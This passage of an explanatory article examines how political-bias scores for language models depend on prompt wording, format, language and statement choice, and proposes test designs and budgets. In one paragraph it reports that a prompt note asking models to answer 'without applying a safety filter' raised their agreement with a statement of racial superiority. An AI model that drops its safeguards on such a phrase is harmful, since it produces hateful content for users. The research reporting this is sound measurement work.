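| Gemma 3 1B | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.59 | 0.60 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 0.67 | 0.69 |

Each figure averages 900 administrations, with standard errors below 0.01, so guessing can't explain the 0.71. The lean also grows with model size in both families, as one would expect if larger models respond to the statements more reliably.

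The small standard errors rule out chance variation between prompts, but not chance in the selection of statements. A model whose answer to each statement was set by an independent coin toss, then stayed the same under every prompt, would have a standard error of zero. It would still have about a 5% chance of giving left-wing answers to at least 13 of the 18 economic statements, which is roughly Gemma 3 27B's share. Its chance of giving libertarian answers to at least 30 of the 43 social statements would be under 1%. The economic figure alone is therefore only moderate evidence that one model's answers form a pattern. All seven larger models lean the same way on both axes, which strengthens the evidence, but by less than seven independent results would, because the models probably learned from much of the same text.

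An average of 0.71 can also arise in two ways. A model with consistent, mostly left-wing opinions may give a left-wing answer to 71% of the statements under every prompt. A model that leans left but has no fixed position on any statement may give a left-wing answer to every statement under 71% of the prompts. Telling them apart requires the share of left-wing answers for each statement, which the average doesn't show.

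### Answers in free text

The PCT's format may produce some of the lean. Röttger and colleagues tested this by having Mistral 7B and GPT-3.5 write about each statement in ten imagined situations, such as a personal blog, a podcast or a town hall meeting. Every prompt told the model to take a clear stance. GPT-4 then sorted the replies into agreement, disagreement or neither, and its labels matched human readers' labels in at least 99% of a sample of 200.

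GPT-3.5 switched from agreeing under most multiple-choice templates to disagreeing under most free-text prompts on 19 of the 62 statements, and Mistral did so on 23. No statement changed in the other direction. On the economic axis, 66.6% of GPT-3.5's changes and 70.0% of Mistral's were from left-wing to right-wing answers. On the social axis, 84.6% and 69.2% were from authoritarian to libertarian answers.

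The percentages are based on few changes. Given the totals of 19 and 23, they are consistent with four of six economic changes for GPT-3.5 and seven of ten for Mistral, and with 11 of 13 and nine of 13 social changes, respectively. Across both models, that makes 11 of 16 economic changes rightward. If each change were equally likely to go left or right, at least 11 of 16 would go right about one time in ten.

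A general tendency to argue against statements could also explain the rightward movement on economics, without any conservative opinions, if the model leaned left to begin with. Suppose a model takes the left-wing side on 70% of economic statements in the multiple-choice format. Agreement is the left-wing answer to nine of them and the right-wing answer to the other nine, so the model agrees with about 6.3 of the first nine and 2.7 of the second. If it then starts to disagree with some of these at random, about 70% of the changes will be from left to right. In free text, human readers marked 79% of the models' sampled replies as disagreement.

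On the social axis, the same tendency would move only about 53% of changed answers in the libertarian direction, assuming that 31 of the 43 statements treat agreement as authoritarian and that the model starts with 70% libertarian answers. The observed shares are higher, so authoritarian answers seem to have been more likely to change than libertarian ones, although 13 changes per model are too few to be sure.

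Mistral would probably stay in the left-libertarian quadrant under this change of format, but it is doubtful that GPT-3.5 would. On the economic axis, Mistral's answers moved right on a net four statements. If the answers were mild, each would add about 0.7 points, for a total of 2.8. Mistral's multiple-choice scores ranged from -6.0 to -3.6, so it would stay on the left. GPT-3.5's net change of two statements would add 1.4 points, which could raise its score under one of the templates from -1.5 to almost zero.

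Free-text answers still varied with the prompt. GPT-3.5 agreed with 13 statements under some of the ten prompts and disagreed with them under others, and Mistral did the same with ten. Those counts are lower than the 23 and 14 in the multiple-choice format, but a model that disagrees with nearly every statement will give fewer conflicting answers anyway.

### Whether the PCT overstates the lean

Averaging over prompts can't remove an error that is present in every version of the questionnaire. Suppose three economic statements are so loaded that almost anyone, left or right, would choose the extreme left-wing answer. Each of those answers is about 0.55 points left of the middle of its statement's range, so together they would move a respondent's score 1.7 points to the left. A model with no political lean could therefore show that shift under every template, order and label. The PCT's zero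 point is arbitrary in this sense, because it is only the average of random answers.

Faulborn and colleagues object that the PCT's makers don't document how they developed the statements or tested them on people. They also say that some statements are loaded and others are irrelevant, such as "astrology accurately explains many things". For comparison, they used questions on political leaning from the World Values Survey, an international survey with documented methods. The combined set had 89 statements.

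The team tested each statement in its original wording, in a paraphrase by GPT-4, and in a version that GPT-4 reversed politically. One of the researchers checked all 178 rewritten statements and had two redone. Combining the three versions with ten prefixes gave 30 prompts per statement. The prefixes included a request for an opinion, a request to judge whether the statement was true, an emotional appeal, a five-point rating scale and an empty prefix. The team ran every prompt three times on each of 11 models and collected 88,110 responses. The models were early ones: GPT-3.5, GPT-4, and versions of Falcon, Llama 2 and Mistral with at most 40 billion parameters.

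Most of the responses were free text, so the team trained a classifier to label each one as agreement, disagreement, neutral or unrelated. They discarded about a third of the data because the classifier was less than 90% confident. The classifier performed well against human labels on the answers they kept.

Their measure of bias doesn't use the PCT's weights. For left-wing statements, it subtracts the share of responses that disagree from the share that agree, and it does the same for right-wing statements:

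bias = [(agree − disagree on right-wing statements) − (agree − disagree on left-wing statements)] / 2

The result runs from -1 (left) to +1 (right). A model that agrees with 60% of left-wing statements and disagrees with 20% scores 0.4 on those statements. If it agrees with 30% of right-wing statements and disagrees with 50%, it scores -0.2 on those, and its bias is (-0.2 - 0.4)/2, or -0.3. A model that agrees with everything has a bias of zero, as does one that argues for both sides. This is an advantage over the PCT's social coordinate, which giving the same answer to every question can push far from the centre.

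No model was clearly on the right. The base models, trained only to continue text, were close to zero, and the versions trained to follow instructions were further left in all three open families. GPT-3.5 had a large left-wing bias, while GPT-4 was near the centre. Even the most biased models were only around the middle of the left-libertarian quadrant. The instruction-trained models leaned left across the prompt prefixes, by amounts that varied most for GPT-3.5. The prefix could change which way a base model leaned. Llama 2 7B was moderately left-wing when the prompt asked for its opinion and strongly right-wing when asked to "please respond".

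The PCT statements overstated the lean of some models compared with the survey's statements. The overall difference was statistically significant for four of the 11 models: GPT-3.5, the instruction-trained versions of Falcon 7B and Mistral 7B, and the basic Llama 2 13B. For GPT-4 and Falcon 40B, the two sets of statements gave about the same result. The PCT's leftward error therefore varies by model, so researchers can't correct for it by subtracting a fixed amount from every score.

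"Overstates" is also accurate only if the survey's statements are the right standard. They are better documented than the PCT's, but the two sets cover different issues, and a model can be further left on some issues than on others. In one of the paper's examples, GPT-3.5 agreed with a PCT statement that people who refuse work "should not expect society's support", and with a survey statement that government should do more to provide for everyone. The paper presents these as opposite responses caused by the framing. In this pair the PCT statement drew the more right-wing answer, which is the reverse of overstating a left-wing lean. A person could also hold both views by supporting generous benefits with a work requirement.

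The comparison weakens claims about how far left a model is more than claims about whether it is left or right. It also can't show whether the PCT's published coordinates are too extreme, because Faulborn and colleagues both added statements and replaced the scoring rule.

### Which of two models is further left

Ranking models requires more precise scores than placing them in a quadrant, because two models can both be clearly on the left and only half a point apart. Faulborn and colleagues compared the rankings of their 11 models under the two sets of statements using Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings match and -1 if one is the reverse of the other. It was 0.71 for the economic dimension and 0.60 for the cultural one. Of the 55 possible pairs of models, about eight changed order on the economic dimension and about 11 on the cultural one.

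The five models of Levy Yeyati and colleagues changed order more often, with four to five of ten pairs reversed between English and either Spanish or French, mainly because their scores were close together. Their English economic scores had a standard deviation of 0.50 points, while switching to Spanish moved a model by 0.80 points on average. Near-ties may explain some of the reversals, but others appeared with both the official translation and the independent one. These were three economic and three social reversals in Spanish, and three economic and four social reversals in French. All three economic reversals in Spanish involved Mistral Large.

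Suppose two models' average scores across prompts differ by one point, and each model's score varies across prompts with a standard deviation of 1.0 point. If two teams each test one of the models with an independently chosen prompt, the measured gap has a standard deviation of √(1.0² + 1.0²), or 1.41 points. If the scores are normally distributed, the models come out in the wrong order about 24% of the time.

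Using the same prompt for both models helps if it pushes them in the same direction, since the shared part of the push drops out of the difference. If ρ is the correlation between the prompt's effects on the two models, the standard deviation of the gap is √(2 × (1 − ρ)):

| Correlation between the prompt's effects on the two models | Standard deviation of the measured gap | Chance of the wrong order |
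|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.41 | 24% |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 16% |
| 0.8 | 0.63 | 6% |

If the correlation is zero, giving models the same prompt doesn't help. In practice, how much it helps seems to depend on what changes. In the study by Levy Yeyati and colleagues, rewording the English statements moved four of the five models to the right. Testing one model on the official wording and another on the reworded version would therefore have produced a false difference of up to 2.5 points. Using either wording for both would have removed much of that difference.

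Opening questions have much less of a common effect across models. In the experiment by Sakhawat and colleagues, the choice of opening question explained 0.53% of the variance in economic scores. If each model answered once per question, variation specific to each model and run would produce about 0.43% even if the questions had no shared effect. The questions therefore had almost no effect common to all seven models, so giving every model the same question would remove little error. Only averaging over several questions would reduce it.

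Giving every model the same prompt can also make a ranking look more general than it is. Levy Yeyati and colleagues gave all five models the same questionnaire in each language, but the models' ranking in English poorly predicted their ranking in French.

These reversals are compatible with Sakhawat and colleagues' finding that differences between models account for 96.9% of the variance, because the reversals occur between models with close scores. A model at -1 and another at -6 will rarely swap places, and a few such pairs are enough to account for most of the variance. GPT-3.5 and GPT-5.2, at -5.65 and -5.71 on the English economic axis, are too close for their order to be meaningful.

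## Designing a political test that gives repeatable results

A study may have to test two models with dozens of prompts to detect a half-point difference between them. Another team can check the result only if the study publishes those prompts. Early studies often neither tested that many prompts nor published the ones they used. Some of the articles that Röttger and colleagues reviewed didn't even quote the instruction that made the model choose an option.

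### What to vary and what to record

To get a repeatable score, a researcher has to vary the prompt features that shouldn't affect it and record everything that stays fixed.

| Design choice | Reason | Cost in model calls |
|---|---|---|
| Many templates | Repeating one template never averages out its effect | None, if each run uses a different one |
| Checked paraphrases and negations | They show whether the model responds to the claim or to the words | None, if the runs share out the versions |
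| Permuted options and labels | They cancel a preference for a place or a letter | None, if the runs share out the arrangements |
| A separate call for each statement | Earlier answers can't influence later ones | 62 calls per run instead of one |
| Dated model identifier and system prompt | Companies change the model behind a name | None |
| Temperature, reasoning mode and length limit | Each can move the score or its spread | None, but reasoning makes each call longer |
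| Count of unusable answers | Models may skip statements selectively | Only the retries |
| Interval across configurations and runs | Repeating one prompt makes the error look too small | Enough configurations, plus some repeats |

Most of these choices require no extra model calls because a researcher can vary several features at once. Suppose a test has ten templates, four arrangements of options and labels, and four versions of each statement. Running every combination five times would take 800 runs, or 49,600 calls at 62 calls per run. If each run instead gets its own random mix of settings, it still takes 62 calls, however many features vary. Debevc and colleagues did this with Latin hypercube sampling, but learned little about the features' combined effects.

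Half of the runs should use negated statements, to cancel out a tendency to agree, and the study should report the two halves separately in case the model responds as if the "not" were missing. Paraphrasing each statement once, then negating both the original and the paraphrase, adds 186 sentences to a 62-statement test. If two people check each new sentence, they make 372 judgements in total, which may take longer than running the test.

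A model's name and date don't fully identify it, because companies add system prompts to their chatbots. *PoliticsBench* (Khetan and Khetan, 2026) quotes one that xAI published in 2025 for its chatbot Grok. The prompt lets the model ignore a user's restrictions when a subjective political question forces a certain format or a partisan response, as the PCT's questions do. A researcher who tests Grok without that prompt might get four-option answers that the public chatbot would not give.

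A test should count unusable answers on the first attempt, separately for each language, because asking again until the model complies hides how often it declined. In *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records*, Chen, Burakowski and colleagues (2026) asked models to vote on motions from several parliaments. Mistral 7B gave unusable answers to 14.9% of the Dutch motions but only 0.8% of the Norwegian ones.

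A study can also calculate how far missing answers could move the score by giving them all their leftmost values, then their rightmost. If 5% of the economic answers are missing, the two PCT scores will differ by about 0.05 × 18 × 1.11, or 1.0 point. That is larger than the sampling error of a well-designed test.

### A budget for 62 statements

This budget is for a test in one language with no political role. It assumes the same spread as the earlier standard-error example, 1.0 point between prompts and 0.5 points between runs of one prompt. If N configurations each get one run, then

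standard error = √((1.0² + 0.5²)/N)

With 80 configurations, the standard error of a model's score is 0.125 points, so a 95% interval extends about 0.25 points to either side. For the gap between two models tested this way, the standard error is about 0.18 points. At the usual 5% significance level, the study would detect a true gap of half a point about 80% of the time.

| Purpose | Runs | Calls |
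|---|---|---|
| 80 configurations, one run each | 80 | 4,960 |
| A second run of 20 of them, to measure variation under a fixed prompt | 20 | 1,240 |
| Total for one model | 100 | 6,200 |
| Total for five models | 500 | 31,000 |

In 2023, Motoki and colleagues ran the test on ChatGPT 100 times with a single prompt wording. A better design, which varies the wording, needs no more runs than that. Researchers who can read the probabilities a model assigns to the answer labels can calculate the variance between repeated runs directly, without running each prompt a second time.

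The 80 configurations should use close to 80 different templates. If the researcher wrote only ten and used each eight times, the template's effect would be averaged over only ten wordings. If the template alone accounts for a standard deviation of 0.7 points, the standard error would then be √(0.49/10 + 0.76/80), or 0.24 points, nearly twice what it would be with 80 templates. Writing more templates takes time but doesn't require extra calls.

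The interval must be calculated from the 80 scores rather than the 4,960 individual answers, because answers given under the same configuration share its effects. A bootstrap that resamples whole configurations accounts for this.

Debevc and colleagues used 300 configurations, or 18,600 readings of a model's probabilities, for each combination of model, precision and role. They describe 300 as a compromise between how precise the estimates are and the amount of computing required. They needed more than 80 configurations partly because they also wanted to estimate the effect of each of 14 languages.

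Newer models may need far fewer configurations. If a model's scores have a total standard deviation of 0.4 points instead of the 1.1 assumed here, about ten configurations give the same standard error. A pilot with 20 configurations (1,240 calls) would give a rough estimate of the standard deviation before the researcher commits to the full test.

### A precise average that no user meets

Averaging over 80 prompts can give a precise figure for a position that no user encounters. Suppose a model scores -6 under half of the prompts and 0 under the other half. Its average is -3, and with enough prompts the interval around that average can be made arbitrarily narrow, even though some users would get a model that scores -6 and the others one that scores 0.

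The average also depends on how often the researcher includes each kind of prompt in the sample. In the main test by Debevc and colleagues, about one configuration in ten included a note that few users would write, telling the model to accept the statement's premise "without applying a safety filter". In the chat version of the test, without a political role, the note raised agreement with a statement of racial superiority by 1.32 steps on the four-answer scale. It also raised social scores by 0.6 to 3.1 points, so including it in a tenth of the configurations would raise the average social score by 0.06 to 0.31 points.

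I think the objection is right about what the figure means, but it doesn't make the figure useless.

If two models, or two versions of one model, answer the same 80 prompts and one averages two points further left, they differ, even if no user sees behavior that matches either average. Publishing the score for every configuration answers much of the remaining objection to averaging, because readers can see the split between -6 and 0 and give more weight to the prompts that matter to them.

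### Testing a model where people use it

Röttger and colleagues recommend matching the test to what users are likely to do in a specific application. For example, a test for slant in news articles would have the model write news articles instead of asking for its opinion of 62 statements. They also recommend extensive robustness checks with every such test, because everything they changed in their own experiments affected the results.

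Finally, they recommend local claims, which cover only the conditions tested, over global ones such as "GPT-3.5 is libertarian". A local claim would be that, in January 2024, version 1106 of GPT-3.5 argued against most Political Compass Test statements when it had to write opinion pieces and similar texts with a clear stance.

Results from Debevc and colleagues support testing the application itself. Political roles changed the larger models' compass scores by several points, but in hate-speech detection they changed the probability of a "hate" verdict by a standard deviation of at most 0.13. In another task, models judged whether the wording of a debate topic was positive or negative towards its subject. Left-wing and right-wing roles lowered accuracy by similar amounts, 9.9 and 11.1 percentage points, while a centrist role lowered it by 2.6, though the task had only 30 topics.

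Each local test covers only one use, so a company with ten uses needs ten tests. The results of these tests aren't necessarily stable either, since the free-text answers that Röttger and colleagues collected also varied with the prompt. That experiment was only partly realistic, because it ordered the chatbot to take a side, which users who want information don't usually do.

Averaging over many neutral prompts is better for comparing models, tracking changes between versions and supporting broad claims, such as which quadrant a model falls in, while a local test is better for deciding whether a model suits a particular job. A researcher can combine the two approaches by drawing the 80 prompts from the setting of interest, such as real requests for news summaries.

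### Human answers as examples

Haller and colleagues tried to make the model less sensitive to wording in the first place. Their method, Questionnaire Modeling, is the one in which models predicted a Swiss politician's answer from 60 of the same person's other answers. The researchers used 192 members of parliament and seven questions to predict, and for each question they calculated

bias = average predicted probability of "yes" − share of members who answered "yes"

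If 60% of members agreed with a statement and the model's average prediction was 45%, its bias would be -15 percentage points.

To test stability, the team reworded each of the seven questions 50 times and measured how much the bias varied. For comparison, they asked the questions without examples and with random answers in place of the real ones. The table gives the standard deviation across rewordings, in percentage points, for the versions trained to follow instructions.

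| Model | No examples | Random answers | Real answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 23.3 | 16.5 | 16.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 25.7 | 17.4 | 14.5 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 30.1 | 19.9 | 11.5 |
| OLMo 7B | 37.4 | 11.6 | 11.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | 25.2 | 21.5 | 21.7 |

Including example answers in the prompt made every model more consistent, but random answers often worked about as well as real ones. Much of the gain therefore seems to come from showing the model the answer format. Only the two largest Llama models clearly did better with real answers than with random ones. OLMo's consistency means little because it nearly always answered "no". The order of the examples, especially which one came last, also affected the results, so researchers who use this method have to vary the order too. The gains may be larger or smaller in newer models than in the older ones tested.

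Questionnaire Modeling measures whether a model misjudges what a population thinks, not the model's default position. A model that correctly predicted every member's answer with full confidence would have a bias of zero, however it answers without examples. Llama 3.1 405B predicted 89% of the answers correctly and had an average absolute bias of only 5 points, but Haller and colleagues warn that such a model may still be biased without the examples.

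The team used about 175 predictions per question, so applying the method to 62 statements would take nearly 11,000 long calls for a single wording. It would also require a representative sample of people who had answered the whole questionnaire.

### Votes on parliamentary motions

Chen and colleagues replaced the questionnaire with 2,701 Dutch, 10,584 Norwegian and 2,480 Spanish motions on which parties had voted. They kept only the part of each motion that proposes an action, so that the arguments for it wouldn't sway the model. The model voted for or against each motion, and could also abstain in the Spanish version. The researchers then compared its votes with each party's.

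They also placed the models on the economic and socio-cultural axes of the Chapel Hill Expert Survey, in which political scientists rate European parties. They fitted a regression that predicts these ratings from the parties' votes, then applied it to the models' votes.

The large number of motions reduces random error. If a model agrees with a party half the time, the measured rate has a standard error of 6.4 percentage points with 62 independent items and 1.0 point with 2,701. The actual gain is smaller because many motions concern the same issues, so they are not independent. Using all the motions from a period also means that no one has to choose the statements.

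The team checked stability by changing the voting instruction in five ways on the Dutch and Norwegian motions. They added detail, reversed the order of the two options, or replaced "for" and "against" with other pairs such as "support" and "oppose". Small models such as Mistral 7B changed a noticeable share of their votes, while GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini rarely did, but the models' overall positions hardly changed.

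This is encouraging, but the team didn't reword the motions, and the models are small or old. Running six versions of the prompt on the Dutch motions takes 16,206 calls, close to the 18,600 readings that Debevc and colleagues needed for 300 configurations of the PCT, but the parliamentary test covers many more items with far fewer prompts.

The models mostly scored close to centre-left parties on economics, which matches the questionnaire results. Their social position was less consistent. On the Dutch map they scored around 5 to 6 on the socio-cultural axis, near moderate or mildly traditional parties, while the progressive parties scored 1 to 2. A tendency to agree could also distort these results, because a model that voted for every motion would agree most with whichever party supported the most motions.

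In a further experiment, Chen and colleagues deliberately varied the political slant by telling the model which party had proposed a motion. Most models became less willing to support motions attributed to right-wing parties. The motion's wording stayed the same, so it can't explain the change. Trying all 15 Dutch parties takes another 40,515 calls.

### Role-play over several turns

PoliticsBench puts models through 20 role-play scenarios, each with four stages of rising pressure and a closing reflection. In one, the police install AI cameras to stop muggings. A privacy group then asks the model's character to sue, crime falls, and the system falsely flags the character as a suspect. Three language models, including two of the eight under test, grade every reply on ten traits, such as egalitarianism and deference to authority. A weighted sum gives a score from -100 (right) to +100 (left).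 One pass through the scenarios takes 100 long replies and at least 300 gradings.

Khetan and Khetan found that role-play drew out clearer positions than direct questions, with commitment to a stance rising from 3.08 to 4.47 on a scale from 0 to 5. But the replies became less stable when the researchers reworded the scenarios. By the later stages, the spread of trait scores across paraphrases had grown by about 1.1 points on a 20-point scale, possibly because each reply becomes part of the next prompt, so small early differences can build up.

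The graders agreed closely (weighted kappa 0.84 to 0.91), but this shows only that they read the same reply in the same way. They gave a deliberately balanced reply an average score of +15.5, so zero on this scale isn't neutral. Khetan and Khetan suggest pairing each scenario with its mirror image, such as a right to refuse service on grounds of faith and an obligation to serve regardless of faith. That would show how much of a score comes from the scenario's slant.

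The paper gives different scores and rankings for the same models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scores 24.8 in one table, where it is the second least left-wing of the eight models, and 27.6 in another, where it is the furthest left. Grok's overall score is -7.8, -17.8 or -22.7, depending on the passage. The figures may average over different stages, but the paper doesn't explain the differences, so a team that repeated the test exactly wouldn't know which result to expect.
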